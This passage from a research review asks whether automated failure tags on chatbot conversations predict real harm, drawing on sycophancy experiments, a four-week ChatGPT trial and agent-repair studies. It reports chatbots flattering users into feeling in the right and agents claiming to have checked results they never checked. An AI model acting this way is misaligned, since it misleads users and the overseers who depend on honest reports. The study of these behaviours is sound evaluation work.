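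Potts and Sudhof were right to report this and to base their main analysis on the remaining data. They say the success model gives similar results with both groups included. But the Midjourney conversations may also affect the earlier study. All of them date from before October 2024, and they make up roughly a quarter of the sample's 17,000 or so conversations from that period. The prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. The earlier study's 100,000 conversations came from the same service in 2023 and 2024, so many of them may also be copies of this prompt. If so, part of the 63% failure rate reflects how often people pasted in this one prompt.

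The Blockman conversations are a problem for any criterion based on what users do. In them, a program passes messages from a group chat to the AI, so we can't infer from the lack of a complaint whether anyone was satisfied.

### Checked results and users' own reports

Two studies from 2026 use outcomes that don't depend on a model's reading of the conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* gave three models 48 tasks each, spread over several turns, and checked the final answers. It also calculated three measures of how well the conversation was going before the last turn. None of these had a detectable association with final failure after adjustment for the turn, the length of the context and how much information the model had received, and all the correlations were close to zero.

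The sample is small, and the measures aren't failure tags. But the earlier conversation clearly affected the final result, since GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 90% to 69% when it could see its own earlier replies. Even so, measures designed to track the quality of the conversation didn't predict which tasks would fail. A team that uses early tags to warn of later failure should first check that the tags predict it better than the length of the conversation does.

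In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) present a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they were trying to do, how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 25 college students supplied 194 usable conversations. Two researchers read each conversation alongside the student's notes, and coded a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated that the student hadn't reached their goal.

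The average rating was 4.19, yet 45 conversations (23%) were failures. Only 12 conversations had a rating of 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failures (73%) got a 3 or better. A monitor that flagged only ratings of 1 or 2 would have missed these. One student rated a long conversation 4 and called it helpful, but added that it "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Eleven of the failures could not be explained from the transcript or the notes.

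Successful conversations had an average rating of 4.54 and failed ones 3.02. The coders used the ratings to decide which conversations had failed, so some gap was to be expected. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails them.

Still, these reports support the WildChat result that longer conversations fail more often. The failure rate students reported was 30% when they had sent a follow-up message and 12% when there was only one exchange, so the WildChat tagger probably didn't create that pattern by itself.

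The 12% is harder to reconcile with WildChat, where the tagger's results imply that about 57% of single-message conversations contained a failure. The students used a newer ChatGPT for different tasks, and they couldn't report mistakes they hadn't noticed, so the tagger may still have been right. Ojewale and colleagues could help explain the gap by running the WildChat tagger on the students' 194 conversations. Where it found a failure and the student reported none, someone could check the answer and ask the student about it.

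## Experiments on whether tagged failures have consequences

A tag can describe a conversation correctly, and even predict what happens to the user afterwards, when the tagged behavior didn't cause the outcome. Suppose a company tags its users' chats for emotional dependence on the chatbot. Of its 1,000 users, 200 were lonely before they started. The tagger tags half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others. A month later, 40% of the lonely users and 10% of the others see less of their friends than before, regardless of what the chatbot said. This decline affects 27% of the tagged users (48 of 180) and 14% of the untagged ones (112 of 820). The tag would help the company find people who may need support, but changing how the chatbot talks wouldn't help them.

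Hard tasks can mislead in the same way. A difficult bug may make a chatbot repeat itself and also make the programmer miss her deadline, even if she would have missed it without the repetition.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that most of its classifiers for emotional cues gave 3 to 10 times as many positive results for spoken conversations as for typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that the voice users' conversations contained more of these cues. Their explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

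Random assignment makes lonely users and hard tasks about equally common in the groups that researchers compare. Researchers can randomly expose some people to a behaviour and others to an alternative, or repair a failure for some users and see whether their results improve. In the shoe buyer's case, exposure would mean deliberately giving half the shoppers the wrong deadline, which few ethics boards would allow. A repair would mean giving half the shoppers a chatbot that looks up the statute, then counting late returns in both groups.

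### A chatbot that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) exposed people to what they call social sycophancy, a behaviour that failure taggers often look for. A socially sycophantic chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image whether or not they deserve it. It can do this while disagreeing with the user's literal words, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

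In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. Participants in all three experiments then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

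The table gives the difference that the endorsing reply made on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
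| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, as one would expect when they already have a view of what happened. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a disapproving reply and in 50% after an endorsing one. The analysis of the letters was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating on a scale.

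A warm, human-like tone didn't change the effect on either judgement. Telling participants that a person, rather than an AI, had written the reply didn't change it either, although they then rated the reply more highly.

In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average, but they couldn't know how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. For sycophancy, random assignment allows a comparison between similar groups of people. Those given the endorsing chatbot thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to return, though it had made them less willing to apologise. Choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore favour the one with the worse effect. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

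It is less clear whether the effect is always for the worse in the live chats. The forum's verdict provides a standard for the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng and colleagues explain that they asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts so that people's views could shift and few would be distressed. Some of these people may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have been the one that misled them.

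The experiments also lack a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. We therefore know how much ratings differed between endorsing and disapproving replies, but not how much each kind of reply contributed to the difference. Its size seems to depend heavily on the disapproving chatbot used for comparison. On a 7-point scale of how much they were in the right, participants who got an endorsing reply averaged about 5 in all three experiments, while the average after a disapproving reply ranged from about 3.3 to 4.2. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the reply, so we don't know whether anyone who had chatted about a real conflict later apologised.

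### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A single reply can change someone's view of a quarrel, but emotional dependence, if chatbots cause it, probably takes longer to develop. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the companion paper to *Investigating Affective Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

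In their October 2025 revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The second result comes from a randomised trial, but the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may see fewer people and also have more time to chat. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and the change in contact with other people was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variance in that change, even if the relationship is causal.

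The earlier companion paper reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for usage time. That adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the condition may affect how long people talk. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Potts and Sudhof's adjustment for conversation length has the same weakness.

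The null result is fairly good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. More than 60% of the recruits didn't finish, and they may have reacted differently from those who did. The researchers took their baseline measure of dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the results omit any change during that week. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effects of using one compared with using none.

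### Did the classifiers agree with the participants?

The trial is especially relevant to failure tags because the researchers also ran 25 automated classifiers, each a prompt for a language model, on its 31,857 conversations. Five check the whole conversation for broad themes, including "Problematic Use" and "Potentially Dependent". The other 20 check for narrower cues, such as the user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name. A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one is positive, so it misses cues in conversations that the broad ones wrongly marked negative.

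The researchers had already compared the classifiers with a survey of ordinary ChatGPT users. Among about 400 people, those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged by the broad classifiers, and by narrow ones such as expressing affection and seeking support. This supports the tags as descriptions of how people talk to the chatbot, since people who call ChatGPT a friend would be expected to speak to it more warmly. The survey doesn't show whether the warmth harmed them.

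In the trial, the classifiers' results correlated with some of the participants' reports but not all. People who were lonelier at the start, or had less contact with other people, had more conversations with emotional cues. The researchers found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use.

That is awkward because two of the broad classifiers are named after these problems. If "Potentially Dependent" measured dependence, we would expect people who reported more dependence in the questionnaire to trigger it more often. The trial may have hidden such a link, though. The researchers told a third of the participants to talk about personal matters, and these participants triggered the classifiers more often whether or not they were dependent. Most people also did little more than the required five minutes a day. Comparing only the participants with no set topic would be a fairer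 test, but it would include only a third of the sample.

Heavy users reported more dependence and had more conversations with emotional cues. This is compatible with the tags measuring dependence, but tags and dependence could each rise with usage without being related to each other. A more informative test compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot and checks whether those with more tags became more dependent.

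The assigned voices come closer to a causal test. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues in the assistant's replies than the neutral one, but not consistently more in users' messages. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned voice on users' well-being. This is some evidence that the extra warmth the classifiers detected had little effect over four weeks. It may still matter over a year, or for a few vulnerable people whose results would barely change the average.

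### Repairing a failure instead of causing it

Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. For severe failures, they can instead try to fix the chatbot for a random half of its users. This is difficult because such failures are rare. If severe reality distortion potential had been as common in the four-week trial as on Claude.ai, the trial's 31,857 conversations would have contained about 24 cases.

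Repair is much easier to test on software agents, because researchers can run the same task repeatedly with and without the change. Cemri and colleagues tried repairs on the agent teams they had studied for MAST. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of research on agents, reports that they refined the definitions of the agents' roles and changed how the system coordinated the agents, but found these measures insufficient on their own. They don't expect better models to be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that even organisations of sophisticated individuals "can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

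An insufficient repair doesn't show that the tagged failure was harmless. After a new role definition, agents may ignore their roles as often as before, so the experiment hasn't tested whether ignoring roles matters. Or the agents may now keep to their roles but fail at a later step they never reached before. To distinguish these cases, a team has to measure both how often the tag occurs and how often the task succeeds, before and after the repair.

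| | Task success rises | Task success stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The tag becomes rarer** | The failure probably mattered | The failure was harmless, another one replaced it, or only its visible sign went away |
| **The tag stays as common** | The change helped in some other way | The repair didn't work |

The team can also calculate in advance how much success should rise if the failure lowers it. Lu and colleagues found that web agents failed more often when they declared a task complete without checking the result. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, agents skip the check in 400 and succeed in 20% of those, but succeed in 50% of the other 600, for a total of 380 successes. A new rule then makes them check in 300 of the 400. If skipping the check caused the whole difference, those 300 tasks should now succeed 50% of the time instead of 20%, which adds 90 successes and raises the total to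 470. If agents skipped the check mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway, the total will stay near 380. A total well above 470 would suggest that the rule also helped in some other way.

These experiments must measure success with a test that doesn't depend on the tagger, such as whether an order went through, because it is easy to remove the tag without removing the failure. For example, if agents are given the new rule "always confirm that you have checked the result", some will write the confirmation and skip the check, and a tagger that reads only the log may count the check as done.

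### From the staged behaviour to the tag

Even a perfect experiment shows only the effect of a behaviour as the researchers staged it. The result supports a failure tag if the tagger identifies the same behaviour in ordinary conversations.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to measure how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. On 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers then checked that the sycophantic chatbot in their live experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, so its level of endorsement was realistic, at least by this measure. The disapproving chatbot was not meant to resemble a commercial one.

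The judge's rates need careful reading before anyone applies them to ordinary chats. They leave out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. On a set of 6,560 statements about harmful actions, the average rate was 47%, but the median model gave only 1,432 replies that counted. A model with both figures would have explicitly endorsed the action in about 10% of all its replies. (The headline figure, that AI endorses users "49% more often than humans", also seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero and no percentage increase on zero is possible.)

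The experiment is less directly relevant to the disempowerment tags, although many of the reality distortion cases involve sycophantic validation. Claude Opus 4.5 might rate a reply that takes someone's side over a borrowed car as "none" or "mild". The severe cases involve people who believe that they are under surveillance or have a divine mission, and a half-point change in someone's willingness to apologise is weak evidence of how a confident "yes" affects such people.

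A study could close the gap by running the tagger on the experiment's own transcripts, without information about which chatbot each person had, and testing whether the tags predict the measured harm. It would have to test this within each condition as well as across all the transcripts, because tags could predict harm overall just by reflecting which chatbot each person had. Suppose 400 people have the endorsing chatbot and 400 have the disapproving one, and the endorsing one lowers willingness to repair by 0.49 points, as in the live chats. The tagger tags 80% of the first group's chats and 10% of the second's, but within each group the tagged people are no less willing to repair than the untagged ones.

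| | Tagged | Untagged |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing chatbot | 320 | 80 |
| Disapproving chatbot | 40 | 360 |
| Average effect on willingness to repair | −0.44 | −0.09 |

Across all 800 chats, the tagged people are 0.35 points less willing to repair, but the tag seems to predict harm only because it identifies which chatbot people were talking to. The tagger could be relying on the endorsing chatbot's frequent use of exclamation marks, in which case it would be useless on another company's chatbot.

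If the tags also predict harm among people who all had the endorsing chatbot, the tagger is probably detecting differences between chats that matter. But this comparison isn't randomised, and a stubborn person who would have refused to apologise anyway may also draw more endorsement out of the chatbot. The researchers should ask people how willing they are to repair the relationship before and after the chat. They could also assign people to several levels of endorsement instead of two, so that more of the variation in the tags comes from the experiment.

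The sample would have to be much larger. The published confidence interval for the live chats implies that willingness to repair has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With 400 people in the endorsing condition and 80% of them tagged, the margin of error on the difference between tagged and untagged people would be about ±0.47 points, nearly as large as the chatbot's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as that effect, a study would need about 2,900 people in that condition alone, although a measure taken before the chat would reduce the number.

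The four-week trial already has much of the data needed to test whether tagged failures have consequences, because it combines randomly assigned chatbots, tagged conversations and questionnaires from the same people. *Investigating Affective Use* relates the tags to how people felt near the start. A test of consequences would relate them to how people changed afterwards, among people who were assigned the same voice and topic and had similar starting scores.

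A tagger that passed would still need a check on ordinary conversations, where a smaller share of its tags will be right if the behaviour is rarer. In the example, 89% of the tagged chats come from the endorsing chatbot. If only 2% of ordinary chats contained the behaviour, only 14% of tagged chats would contain it at the same error rates, and the average effect on the tagged users would be about 0.07 points instead of 0.44. To see which figure is closer, researchers could have people compare tagged ordinary chats with the staged ones, and ask consenting users a week later whether they had made up with the other person.
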